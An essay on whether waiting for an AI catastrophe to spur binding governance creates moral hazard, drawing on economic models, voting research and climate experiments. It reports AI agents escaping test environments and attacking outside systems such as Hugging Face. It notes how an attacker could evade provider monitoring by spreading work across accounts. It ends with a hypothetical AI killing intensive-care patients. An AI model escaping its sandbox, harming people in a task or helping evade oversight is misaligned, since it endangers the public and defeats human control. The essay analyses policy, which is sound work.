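# Waiting for an AI disaster to make governance possible: moral hazard and ethics

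## What waiting for an AI disaster means

No worldwide treaty limits how capable or dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system a company may build. Many researchers want governments to agree on such limits because they think future systems could escape human control or help someone carry out an attack on an enormous scale. Many of them also expect that governments will accept binding limits only after a serious accident frightens them. Some people treat this forecast as an excuse to do little in the meantime, or are tempted to wish for the accident, while others see it as a reason to have proposals ready.

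### Who expects it

The starkest statement of the forecast is second-hand. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, says he heard it in private from the chief executive of a leading AI company. In February 2026 Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that this executive had little hope left and saw a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" as "the best case", since governments would then start to regulate. Chernobyl was the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in 1986.

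Russell had already explained the executive's reasoning more fully in an interview with Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. By this reasoning, the companies are in an arms race, and no company can pull out alone, because its rivals would overtake it and its chief executive would lose the job. Only governments can stop the race, but they will not do so without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Without regulation, the race ends with the end of humanity. The executive therefore sees the smaller disaster as the best outcome available, though Russell describes him as worried about such an event.

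The public knows of the remark only through Russell, who will not name the executive who made it, and it is only that man's opinion. Russell adds that other chief executives have privately told him they wish they could stop, but they could wish that without thinking a disaster necessary. Gilman attributes the conclusion to the industry's leadership as a whole in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, an essay on a podcast conversation in which Russell retold the story, but the story doesn't support so broad a claim.

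Others have said similar things under their own names. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, expects an AI "Chernobyl" in 2026 or 2027 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He means an attack that brings down power grids or the world's financial system for an extended period, which he thinks "may be enough to make people really pay attention". Mario Herger, a researcher on technology trends, wrote in 2021 of an "AI Pearl Harbor". He thought AI safety would become a priority only after an attack had killed thousands of people or stolen hundreds of billions of euros from a government (Cuthbertson, 2025, *It’s going to take a catastrophic event*). Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, found company executives who see no chance of regulation passing now and want to shape the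 laws that American leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe.

These statements don't come from a survey, so they show that the forecast is common among prominent people in the field but not what share of them hold it. They also differ in strength. Many of the insiders who spoke to Curi expect a major event within six to twelve months, which is a prediction about accidents, not about whether governments need one to act. The executive Russell cites thinks a disaster is necessary, while Hinton says only that one "may be enough".

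Russell himself rejects waiting. At ATxSummit, a technology conference held in Singapore in May 2026, he told governments and industry "Don't wait for Chernobyl", as Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn* reports. He argued that after such a disaster the public would respond as well as regulators, demanding that the companies shut the technology down, and that the trillions of dollars invested in it would be wasted. Other speakers pressed for early action without using the comparison. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University listed measures that governments could take at once, including registering AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and preventing them from copying themselves without control. Russell's position is consistent, because one can think that governments will probably not act until something terrible happens and still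 urge them to act sooner.

### The terms of the debate

A *warning shot* is an AI incident short of irreversible catastrophe that could persuade people that a larger danger is real. An incident can be a warning shot even if nobody heeds it. Hinton puts the events of summer 2026 in this class. AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton compared the agents' actions to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, according to *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a report by the Hungarian news site 444.

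What Hinton calls a Chernobyl would be a *survivable catastrophe*, a disaster that does grave harm but leaves societies able to respond and change course. The term covers disasters of very different sizes. In the conversation with Gilman, Russell said that Chernobyl killed about four thousand people and COVID twenty million, five thousand times as many. He also counts an engineered pathogen among the forms an AI Chernobyl might take. Someone who calls a "Chernobyl-scale" event the best case may therefore be accepting far more deaths than the name suggests.

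A *near miss* is an event that could have caused grave harm but did not. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles in flight. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, to report an attack, but he distrusted the computer and did not. Cuthbertson recounts that it was a false alarm, caused by sunlight reflected off clouds. A near miss can serve as a warning only to people who hear of it and understand how close it came to disaster.

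In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the agenda. Herger's phrase refers to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which killed 2,400 people and brought the United States into the Second World War. Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, hopes that a record of smaller harms will improve the technology without such a disaster. He cites acid rain, river pollution and oil spills as symbols of damage that spurred change. An oil spill is a focusing event, but acid rain does its damage over years, so if McGregor is right, people sometimes act on harm that builds up gradually.

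A *policy window*, a term from the political scientist John Kingdon, is a short period in which a proposal that was politically out of reach can pass. A focusing event or an election may open one. Russell told Gilman that the White House had quietly begun to discuss with AI companies a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States. He said such a conversation would have been unthinkable six months earlier. If he is right, a window had begun to open. Official alarm can pass quickly, as another case in Gilman's essay shows. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model Fable 5 three days after release because of the model's capacity for cyberattacks, and the government lifted the restriction a couple of weeks later.

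A *binding agreement* is a treaty or similar commitment between states that creates legal obligations. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to make chemical weapons and requires them to admit inspectors. International meetings on AI have produced nothing comparable. According to Courthouse News, the three summits before the one in New Delhi in February 2026 produced only voluntary agreements from technology companies. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration that AI should be safe and trustworthy, among other things, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it.

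The executive spoke of governments regulating, which a single government can do at home. A binding agreement between rival states requires more, so his remark doesn't necessarily apply to one. In Singapore, Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, said that if countries adopt very different rules, companies may move their activity to wherever the rules suit them, which is one reason to want such an agreement. A disaster that led to strict law in one country could leave this problem unsolved.

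### Three meanings of moral hazard

Critics of waiting often use the term *moral hazard*, which comes from insurance. It means taking less care because someone or something else is expected to bear the cost of a risk. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in a hundred chance of burning down over the next ten years, and rewiring it for $1,000 would halve that chance. Rewiring would save an uninsured owner $1,500 on average (half of one per cent of $300,000), so it is worth the money. It would save a fully insured owner nothing, because the insurer pays for the house either way. The insured owner therefore leaves the wiring as it is, and a fire is more likely than it would otherwise be, even though the owner doesn't want one and has done nothing dishonest. To discourage this, insurers commonly make the owner pay the first part of any loss.

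In arguments about AI the phrase covers three kinds of conduct, and the same house can illustrate them all.

*Deferral* is when a ministry or campaign group puts off work on governance because it expects a later disaster to make the work easier. It resembles an insured owner putting off rewiring because the insurer will pay for any damage. But an insurer has signed a contract to pay, while nobody has contracted to deliver a treaty after an AI disaster, so deferral is more like skipping the rewiring in the hope that a neighbour will pay. A reader of Gilman's essay pressed this point, asking why governance that people neglect, degrade and defund today should be fit to rescue anyone tomorrow.

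*Taking risks that endanger others.* If the house were in a terrace, a fire would spread to families who had no say about the wiring. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell accuses governments of permitting this kind of risk by letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The executives would suffer in a catastrophe too, but they and their investors collect much of the gain while everyone shares the danger. Some executives have themselves estimated that the danger is large. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity at 25 per cent, and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10 per cent. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said that they would stop if everyone else did, so the lack of a way to stop together may be a bigger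 problem than carelessness. Either way, the companies would be imposing this risk even if nobody had thought that a disaster might lead to better laws.

*Standing to gain from the harm.* In the final case, the owner has insured the house for twice its value. A fire would now be profitable, so an investigator would have reason to suspect the owner of starting it. People in the AI debate direct this suspicion at two groups. One is the AI companies, whose warnings of catastrophe, on a cynical reading, advertise the power of their products. Russell rejects that reading in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, because Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, warned of extinction before that company existed, and the mathematician Alan Turing was already predicting in 1951 that machines would take control. This is a fair answer about where the warnings came from,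 but it explains less about why a company repeats them now that it has shares to sell.

The other group is *safety advocates*, the people who campaign or do research for stronger limits on dangerous AI, wherever they work. An accident would bear out their warnings and might lead to the laws they want. That gives them a possible motive to want an accident, but it doesn't show that they do.

### Four disputed claims

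Four claims about waiting are in dispute:

1. Expecting a disaster to bring governance makes people do less about governance now.
2. It is wrong to hope for a disaster, even a survivable one.
3. Safety advocates want accidents to happen.
4. Preparing proposals for the period after a disaster is prudent.

None of these four follows from another, or from the denial of another. But they are easy to confuse, and this can lead people to suspect that someone who drafts a treaty for use after an accident wants the accident to happen.

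Only evidence about how people behave can show whether expecting a disaster makes them complacent. Two campaigners might both expect a major incident within the year. Neither wants it, and both think it wrong to hope for one and believe in having drafts ready. One decides that lobbying is pointless until the incident happens, while the other works harder in the time left. The claim about complacency is true if enough people respond like the first campaigner.

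Evidence about who is slacking, who wants what and which drafts are useful cannot settle the moral question of whether hoping for a disaster is wrong. Two people might agree on all of that evidence and still disagree about whether a wish that nobody acts on can be wrong. Such a wish might be wrong even if nobody held it. It also matters what counts as hoping. Russell's executive ranked a disaster above the alternatives he thought likely, and Gilman describes the attitude as "hoping for a survivable catastrophe". A patient with gangrene may call amputation the best case but would still choose a drug if one could cure it. If the executive would likewise prefer regulation without any disaster, as Russell's account suggests, then "hope" is a loose word for what he expressed.

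The charge that safety advocates want accidents is a claim about their desires. Expecting an accident could have made them all lazy even if none of them wants one, and some might want one innocently. The executive's remark is weak evidence for the charge, since he runs one of the companies in the race and dreads the event he described.

The value of preparation depends on how likely a disaster is, whether proposals written beforehand would fit the disaster that came, and what else the drafters could have done with their time. It does not depend on how the drafters feel about a disaster, so someone who secretly longs for an accident may still write an excellent draft. Dreading an accident does not make a draft useful either, for instance if the public reacts as Russell predicts and accepts nothing except shutting the technology down. Whether preparation is prudent also depends on its purpose,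 and the planning that Curi describes may serve the companies well and the public badly. Preparation could be prudent even if the people doing it were complacent, having stopped working on what could be done before a disaster.

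## How expecting a disaster can reduce preparation now

Campaigners who expect an AI disaster soon could sensibly do less now if the disaster would lead to governance without their work, or more if it would achieve little without that work.

### Substitutes and complements

A small model makes the difference exact. Let p be the chance of a disaster that opens a policy window in time, meaning early enough for an agreement to prevent something worse. Let e be the effort that people put into governance now, from 0 for none to 1 for all they could manage. Let a(e) be the chance of a binding agreement if no such disaster happens, and b(e) the chance if one does. The overall chance of agreement is

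(1 − p) × a(e) + p × b(e)

Extra effort raises both chances, at rates a′(e) and b′(e). The value of a little more effort is (1 − p) × a′(e) + p × b′(e), an average that gives b′(e) more weight as p grows. If b′(e) is larger than a′(e), a more likely disaster makes effort more valuable, and effort and disaster are *complements*. If b′(e) is smaller, it makes effort less valuable, and they are *substitutes*.

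In the earlier example, insurance was a substitute for rewiring the house. Clearing the drive so that a fire engine can reach the house is different, because the owner has more reason to do it when a fire is more likely.

This can make a large difference, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that without a disaster the chance of agreement is 5 per cent if nobody makes any effort and 15 per cent if everyone does all they can, so a(e) = 0.05 + 0.10e. Suppose also that in the substitutes case, governments frightened by a disaster will probably agree whatever anyone did beforehand, so b(e) = 0.60 + 0.05e. In the complements case, they achieve little unless others have prepared beforehand, so b(e) = 0.10 + 0.50e.

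| Case | Chance of disaster (p) | Agreement with no effort | Agreement with full effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.2 | 16% | 25% | 9 points |
| Substitutes | 0.6 | 38% | 45% | 7 points |
| Complements | 0.2 | 6% | 24% | 18 points |
| Complements | 0.6 | 8% | 42% | 34 points |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the marginal value of effort falls from 0.09 to 0.07 if effort and disaster are substitutes, and rises from 0.18 to 0.34 if they are complements. Because this value is always positive, even in the substitutes case a likely disaster gives people a reason to stop only if they must give something up to make the effort. For example, an official might think that full effort justifies the staff time and political favours it requires only if it adds at least 8 percentage points to the chance of agreement. He will work at both values of p if he believes effort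 and disaster are complements, but if he believes they are substitutes, he will work when p is 0.2 and stop when it is 0.6.

Whether expecting a disaster makes people complacent therefore depends on which case they believe they are in, and they may be wrong. Suppose p is 0.6. If the official stops work because he believes he is in the substitutes case when he is really in the complements case, the chance of agreement drops from 42 per cent to 8 per cent. If he makes the opposite mistake and keeps working, he gains 7 points for effort that he values at 8. Some campaigners argue that a disaster will persuade only people who have already learned what it would mean. If they are right, the complements case is closer to the truth, and an official who stops work is making the more serious mistake.

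People can also misjudge p, which includes only disasters that societies survive, that come soon enough and that lead governments to consider an agreement. Someone who thinks a major AI disaster is 60 per cent likely, but expects only one in three such disasters to meet these conditions, should put p at 0.2.

Expecting a disaster can also change which kinds of work people do. Lobbying for a vote this autumn is partly wasted if a disaster the following spring would have brought the vote anyway. Training people to inspect data centres could be more useful after a disaster, when governments might suddenly want inspectors. A campaign group that expects a disaster might therefore lobby less and train more people, and an observer who counted only its meetings with legislators would wrongly conclude that its total effort had fallen.

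The model omits an important effect of safety work, which can make the disaster itself less likely. In the substitutes case with no effort, lowering p from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the chance of agreement from 38 per cent to 16 per cent. Someone who cared only about getting an agreement would have to regret that improvement, but most people would welcome it, because an agreement is a means of preventing disasters and the lives this one would have taken also matter.

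### Why rivals wait for each other

In the model so far, one person chooses how much effort to make. But governments and companies choose separately, and each would like someone else to bear most of the burden of an agreement. Economists study such standoffs with the *war of attrition*, a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize, fighting hurts both, and the one that holds out longer wins.

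Alesina and Drazen (1989; journal version 1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed*, used this model to explain why countries put up with ruinous inflation for years after everyone has accepted that it must end. In their version, a government loses revenue and covers the gap partly by borrowing and partly through harmful taxes, with inflation as the main example. To stop relying on these, it must raise ordinary taxes, which two groups have to share. Whichever group gives way first pays more than half. Both groups lose from delay, but each knows only the size of its own loss.

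At every moment, each group weighs what it would lose by holding out a little longer against the chance that its rival will give way in that time, multiplied by what it would then gain. Suppose a group loses 2 from a month of delay and would gain 20 from its rival's surrender. It should hold out as long as it thinks the chance of surrender that month is above one in ten. At first surrender may look likely enough, since the rival might be suffering badly. But with each month that passes without a surrender, the group learns that its rival is tougher than it might have been. Eventually the chance is too low to justify more delay, and the group gives way itself.

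The groups delay because the bill is split unequally and because they don't know which of them suffers more from delay. If they were going to split the bill evenly, they would settle at once, because neither could gain by waiting. The more unequal the split, the longer they wait on average. If everyone knew which group suffered more from delay, that group would give in immediately, because it could not hope to outlast the other. A single decision-maker who had to pay the whole bill would not wait either.

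Such a standoff may end on terms that were tried or rejected earlier. As Alesina and Drazen point out, the programme with which Raymond Poincaré stabilised the French economy in 1926 was much like the one he had tried in 1924. Israel's successful programme of July 1985 likewise contained many measures that its government had previously rejected. In their model, a rejected plan can become acceptable because the costs of delay have accumulated, without any sharp change in outside circumstances. This counts against the idea that only a disaster can break a deadlock.

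A crisis can still break a deadlock sooner by making delay more expensive. If the monthly cost in the example rises from 2 to 6, the group should give way earlier, once it thinks the chance of its rival's surrender is below 30 per cent. Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, showed that a crisis can even leave people better off overall. For instance, a deadlock that costs 2 a month for 60 months costs 120 in total, while a crisis that costs 10 a month but forces a settlement after six months costs 60.

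Drazen and Grilli considered indexation, which ties payments such as wages to prices and so softens the pain of inflation. In their model, indexation raises inflation and delays reform, but on average it leaves social welfare unchanged. Under their assumptions, removing this protection would therefore bring reform forward without making society better off. Their result is not a reason for governments to let people suffer in order to speed it up.

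Parts of this model fit AI well. Amodei and Hassabis have each said that they would stop if everyone else did, which sounds like rivals who accept the need for a settlement but will not go first. A state that halted its largest training runs before its competitors did would be bearing more than its share of the burden. Under this model, expecting a disaster could also cause delay even if no one is lazy. Alesina and Drazen remark that rivals may hold out until outside circumstances change, even or especially when they can foresee the change, and that one side may then concede quickly. If the United States and China each expected an AI accident to frighten the other more, both would have a reason to wait for it.

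The historical evidence that crises bring reform is mixed even in economics. In *Who Adjusts and When*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found, in a large sample of countries, that governments were more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control during a crisis, at the start of a new government's term, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. But in *Do economic crises lead to policy reform*, Campos and Nugent describe work covering more than 150 countries in which significant reform followed extremely high inflation but did not reliably follow large budget deficits or falling incomes. In their own research with Cheng Hsiao, on about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000, economic crises mostly had little effect on the opening of trade and labour markets, or even held it back. Political crises often helped trade reform but hindered labour reform.

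These findings may differ because a crisis pushes governments to end whatever is hurting people at the time. Controlling inflation ends an inflation crisis, while freeing trade may not. In that case, an AI disaster would lead to an international agreement only if governments saw the agreement as the way to stop the harm. They might instead prefer to ban one product or prosecute one company.

The case for a beneficial crisis depends on assumptions that fail if the crisis may be irreversible. Alesina and Drazen assume that the groups live forever, so both survive to benefit from the recovery however bad inflation becomes. The crisis in the earlier example caused a loss of 60 and ended a deadlock that would have caused a loss of 120. If it also carried a one in ten chance of an irreversible loss of 1,000, its expected loss would be 160, which is worse than the deadlock.

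That danger makes delay more harmful, so rivals who understood it ought to settle sooner. But people feel inflation every time they go shopping, while a growing chance of an irreversible AI accident may hurt no one until the accident happens. The race also makes money for the companies that lead it, whereas delay in the inflation model hurts both sides from the start. And each group in the model knows how much delay harms it, but nobody can say precisely how much another year of racing harms a country.

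Two further differences would matter even if every AI disaster were survivable. A parliament can enforce a tax settlement, but no higher authority can enforce an agreement between states, so a state that concedes must worry that its rival will cheat. The model also assumes everyone agrees that something has to change, whereas some governments may not believe that AI needs strict limits. In that case, the delay is an ordinary disagreement, and a disaster might end it by changing those governments' minds rather than by making it harder for them to hold out.

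### Waiting for better evidence

The best case for waiting is that governments will write better rules when they know more. Early rules may target the wrong danger, and laws can be hard to change once companies and officials have organised their work around them. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives *option value*.

Suppose the danger will come from one of two sources and each source needs its own rule. A rule costs 10 to impose, and the correct one prevents 30 of harm. A government that imposes both rules today gains 10. If it waits until it knows which source is dangerous, it can impose just one and gain 20. Waiting is better if the delay itself causes losses of less than 10.

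With an irreversible danger, the expected loss from waiting can easily be greater than that. If acting today would cut the chance of a loss of 1,000 by two percentage points, waiting adds 20 to the expected loss, and the government should impose both rules now. Option value can also favour restraint in building AI, which could mean holding a system back while researchers study it. A legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, though perhaps slowly and after it has done some damage, but nobody may be able to recall a dangerous system that has escaped.

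In January 2026, Dario Amodei made a version of the case for waiting. He thought that much more significant action might eventually be right, but that it would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules with a chance of addressing it. In September, after the July attack on Hugging Face, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Slowing an industry down is significant action, so he seems to have moved considerably from his January position. He may still want stronger evidence, though, since evaluators inside the companies would be one way of getting it.

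Waiting for evidence about which rules would be best is different from waiting for the political will to pass any. A disaster could provide both, so the two are easy to confuse. One test is whether someone would support strict rules today if there were enough votes to pass them. Russell's anonymous executive apparently would, because he already thinks that only governments can stop the race. Judging by his January statement, Amodei would have wanted more evidence first.

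Evidence can arrive without a disaster. Researchers can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and investigators can study an attack in which nobody died. A near miss can also provide evidence, although people sometimes take one as proof that the safeguards work. Anyone who is really waiting for evidence should be able to describe a result that would be enough. If no test result or minor incident could satisfy them, they are probably either waiting for political will or opposed to the rules and unwilling to say so.

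A disaster might not provide the evidence needed to write good rules. It would prove that AI can do terrible harm, which is the first half of Amodei's condition. The second half is knowing enough to write a rule that works, which requires reconstructing what happened. Investigators will need records of what the system did, legal access to those records, and the skill to interpret them. Governments have to arrange these in advance, so a person who expects to learn from a disaster has a reason to prepare for one. In the model's terms, this kind of effort and the disaster are complements.

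### What voters reward

Officials may neglect preparation because it wins them no votes, a reason that has little to do with their forecasts. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with election results in the 3,141 counties of the United States across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They allowed for national conditions in each election year and compared each county with itself over time, so a county's lasting loyalty to one party could not explain the results.

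The president's party gained votes in counties where the government spent more on relief after disasters. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, earthquake planning and firefighter training, had no detectable effect on the vote.

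Yet by their estimate, an extra dollar spent on preparedness reduced damage by about $7.37 within a single election cycle and by about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government nevertheless spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would prevent somewhat less damage per dollar.

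The two economists also tested several explanations for what the voters did. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the result does not seem to arise because the benefits take years to appear and a later president gets the credit. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spending over the previous three years, so voters do not seem to remember only recent events. The kind of relief mattered more. Payments to individuals won votes, while relief that benefited a community as a whole, such as money for clearing debris, did not.

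An AI treaty would also benefit everyone together rather than pay individual voters. If voters respond to it as they do to debris removal, politicians may get little credit for it even after a disaster. They might get more credit for compensating the victims, which would not address the cause of the disaster.

Very prominent disasters can change what voters will pay for, at least for a while. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, although experts had already warned about the state's levees. In New Orleans, the concern did not last. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern. The survey questions differed, so the fall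 is not quite as steep as it looks. More generally, Healy and Malhotra found that counties that suffered more damage did not receive significantly more preparedness spending.

*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's policy summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, concludes that voters want preparedness more than legislators suppose, and that legislators could win votes by offering it. This need not contradict the county results, since people may favour preparedness when asked about it and still not think of it when they vote. Research by Bechtel and Mannino, reported by Washington University in St Louis (WashU, 2021), concluded that people oppose spending on preparedness because they have missing or mistaken information about its advantages over relief, not because they lack experience of disasters. If that is right, explaining those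 advantages could increase support for preparedness in a way that living through a flood does not.

Only part of this applies to AI. Elected officials who think about AI face similar incentives, and they may have even less to gain from preparing, because floods recur in the same places while nobody has yet lived through an AI catastrophe. Wealthy companies would also oppose limits on AI, and levees rarely face such opposition. But nobody in the county data put off a project because they expected a hurricane to make it easier. The data show why officials might neglect preparation even if they never think about a future disaster, so they are not direct evidence that people deliberately wait for one. They are even weaker evidence about safety advocates, who do not stand for election.

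### Whether hearing of a remedy makes people relax

Climate researchers have tested something closer to deferral, which is whether the promise of a future remedy weakens the will to cut emissions, as many people worry. One such remedy is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away, for instance with particles released high in the atmosphere. Another is carbon removal, which would take carbon dioxide out of the air. This is another substitutes case, except that the expected substitute for acting now is a future technology instead of a future disaster.

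The experiments on solar geoengineering mostly don't support the worry. *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz, 2015) reports a field experiment with more than 650 people. Those who were told about aerosol injection did more to limit climate change than those who were not. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked Americans how they would vote on a national carbon tax. Information about geoengineering made people significantly more likely to support the tax.

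The results for carbon removal conflict. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and her colleagues ran an online experiment with 984 American adults in 2017. People who read about carbon removal in general or about machines that capture carbon from the air saw climate change as less of a threat, which made them less willing to support policies to cut emissions. This effect was stronger among conservatives than liberals, though other effects of the reading partly offset it in some cases. Reading about planting forests did not lower support in this way and directly raised it among conservatives.

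In later experiments by Campbell-Arvai, Kaitlin Raimi and others, summarised by the Ford School at the University of Michigan, discussing carbon removal did not reduce support for climate policy. In a much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, messages about both kinds of technology mostly did not change people's willingness to support an environmental charity. Dörpmund et al. (2025) describe the findings on carbon removal as mixed and highly dependent on context.

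Two opposite reactions could produce this pattern. People who hear of a remedy may relax because the problem now looks easier to solve, or they may worry more because they think scientists would hardly consider dimming the sun unless things were very bad. Solar geoengineering frightens far more people than planting trees does, so the way researchers describe a remedy could determine which reaction is stronger.

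A forecast of an AI disaster could also provoke either reaction. In the 2017 experiment, people's support fell because they felt less threatened, but a person who expects an AI Chernobyl presumably feels more threatened, so the forecast alone may not make people complacent. Complacency is more likely if they also believe that the disaster will be survivable and that governments will then solve the problem, since that belief can make the final outcome feel safe. Researchers could test this by telling one group that a serious AI accident is likely, and telling another group the same thing but adding that the accident would probably lead to a treaty.

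The climate experiments have other limits as evidence about AI governance. Most participants were members of the public who read a short text, then answered questions or made a small choice, often within minutes. Professional campaigners and civil servants think about their issue for years, and their salaries and colleagues may keep them working whatever they expect. They are also more likely to have a settled theory of how political change happens. This could make them resist complacency, or make them more consistently complacent if they believe that laws pass only after a disaster.

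No published study appears to have measured whether AI safety advocates or officials work less when they expect a disaster. The evidence is anecdotal. Campaigners complain of colleagues who hope a warning shot will spare them from having to persuade people, but these complaints don't show how common the attitude is or whether those colleagues work less. A survey could ask advocates how likely they think a disaster is and how they spend their time, but it would have trouble separating cause from effect, because failing to persuade people may lead advocates to expect a disaster. Expecting a catastrophe seems to have led the company executives whom Curi describes to shift their effort towards the laws that might follow one, with no sign that they work less.

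## Whether a disaster is needed and whether it would be enough

Someone who puts off work on AI governance until after a disaster is betting that the disaster will come in time, that people will understand what caused it, and that governments will respond by limiting dangerous AI. They are also assuming that governments won't act without a disaster. Any of these assumptions could be false even if a serious accident is nearly certain.

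### Eight conditions

Researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI have proposed eight conditions a disaster must meet to bring about effective action. The table applies them to a pandemic that someone causes with AI's help, one of the disasters people most often have in mind.

| Condition | What it requires | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Plausible |
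| Timely | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse | Uncertain |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises those whose minds have to change | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did | Doubtful |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development instead of asking for more | Doubtful |
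| Response available | A worked-out policy exists, with credible people to promote it | Depends on earlier work |

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 17 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too low, because some conditions tend to hold together (a worse disaster is usually more visceral and more surprising) and others are helpful but not essential. Acid rain, for example, spurred change without being sudden. But the calculation shows how someone could be confident that a disaster will happen and still be wrong to count on its results.

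The pandemic is plausible because AI systems already enable more people to do dangerous work on pathogens. Companies try to stop their models from helping, but their safeguards are imperfect and do little to prevent misuse of open models, because anyone can download and alter them.

An AI disaster might come early enough for governance to help, but leave governments too busy responding to it to act on AI. Officials would be occupied with hospitals, vaccines and the economy while AI companies carried on much as before. For example, OpenAI published GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, during the first months of COVID.

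The next three conditions are easy to meet. Estimates of excess deaths from COVID range from 15 million to 35 million, and nobody would overlook another pandemic on that scale.

The first problem is that an outbreak could be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID came from and where the 1918 influenza began. To blame AI, investigators would have to find the source of the outbreak, show that a person had made the pathogen, and show that AI had made a real difference to that person's work. The pathogen itself might carry no sign of any of this.

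The best evidence that an AI model helped an attacker would be the records of the company whose model was used, but the company may not have them. It might keep only the conversations its filters flag as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models so that no single conversation looked suspicious, and a competent attacker would avoid any service that monitors its users.

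If investigators proved AI's role anyway, doctors would probably already be using AI to develop treatments, and officials might want it to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many people would conclude that the world needed better AI for its defence, so the backlash would be weak. Governments could also respond in a more familiar way, by preparing for the next pandemic without intervening in AI development.

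A disaster may not lead to a ban even on research suspected of causing it. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for halting frontier AI development, gives the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more infectious. Biosecurity experts had warned about this research before COVID, and afterward many experts thought an accidental lab leak was at least possible. A ban would have disrupted little, because few scientists do this work. Yet in August 2025 the research continued largely unhindered around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more partisan, which may have made a ban harder to pass.

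This is good evidence that millions of deaths do not guarantee a sensible response. It is weaker evidence about a disaster with a known cause, because nobody has proved that a laboratory leak started COVID, and proof might have led to a ban.

A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to attribute to AI. AI agents leave traces, such as code that changes faster than a person could type, and the company that runs the model may detect the attack itself. People could also feel the effects of such an attack directly even if it did little damage. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They damaged nothing physical, but the company shut down the pipeline and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The hackers who cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 did something technically harder, but the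 power came back within hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

People have expected cyberattacks for decades, so an AI-enabled one might not change their minds about AI. The obvious remedy would be more AI, used to find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. If a hostile government were responsible, most of the anger would fall on that government.

### What people have to know beforehand

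Some campaigners think that a disaster teaches people very little on its own. In their view, it will move people to act only if they already know that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, if they can quickly recognise that it has happened, and if it points to something they should do next.

Suppose an AI system controls the machines in many intensive-care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead. It kills several thousand of them, by different means in different places. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty firmware update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. Commentators discuss the poor state of hospital technology. One victim's family suspects he was murdered for knowing something important. When investigators finally identify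 the AI system as the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still listening don't believe it. A few people ask whether doctors should have kept such patients alive, and a debate about end-of-life care begins. People worry less the next time something similar happens, because they have heard it before.

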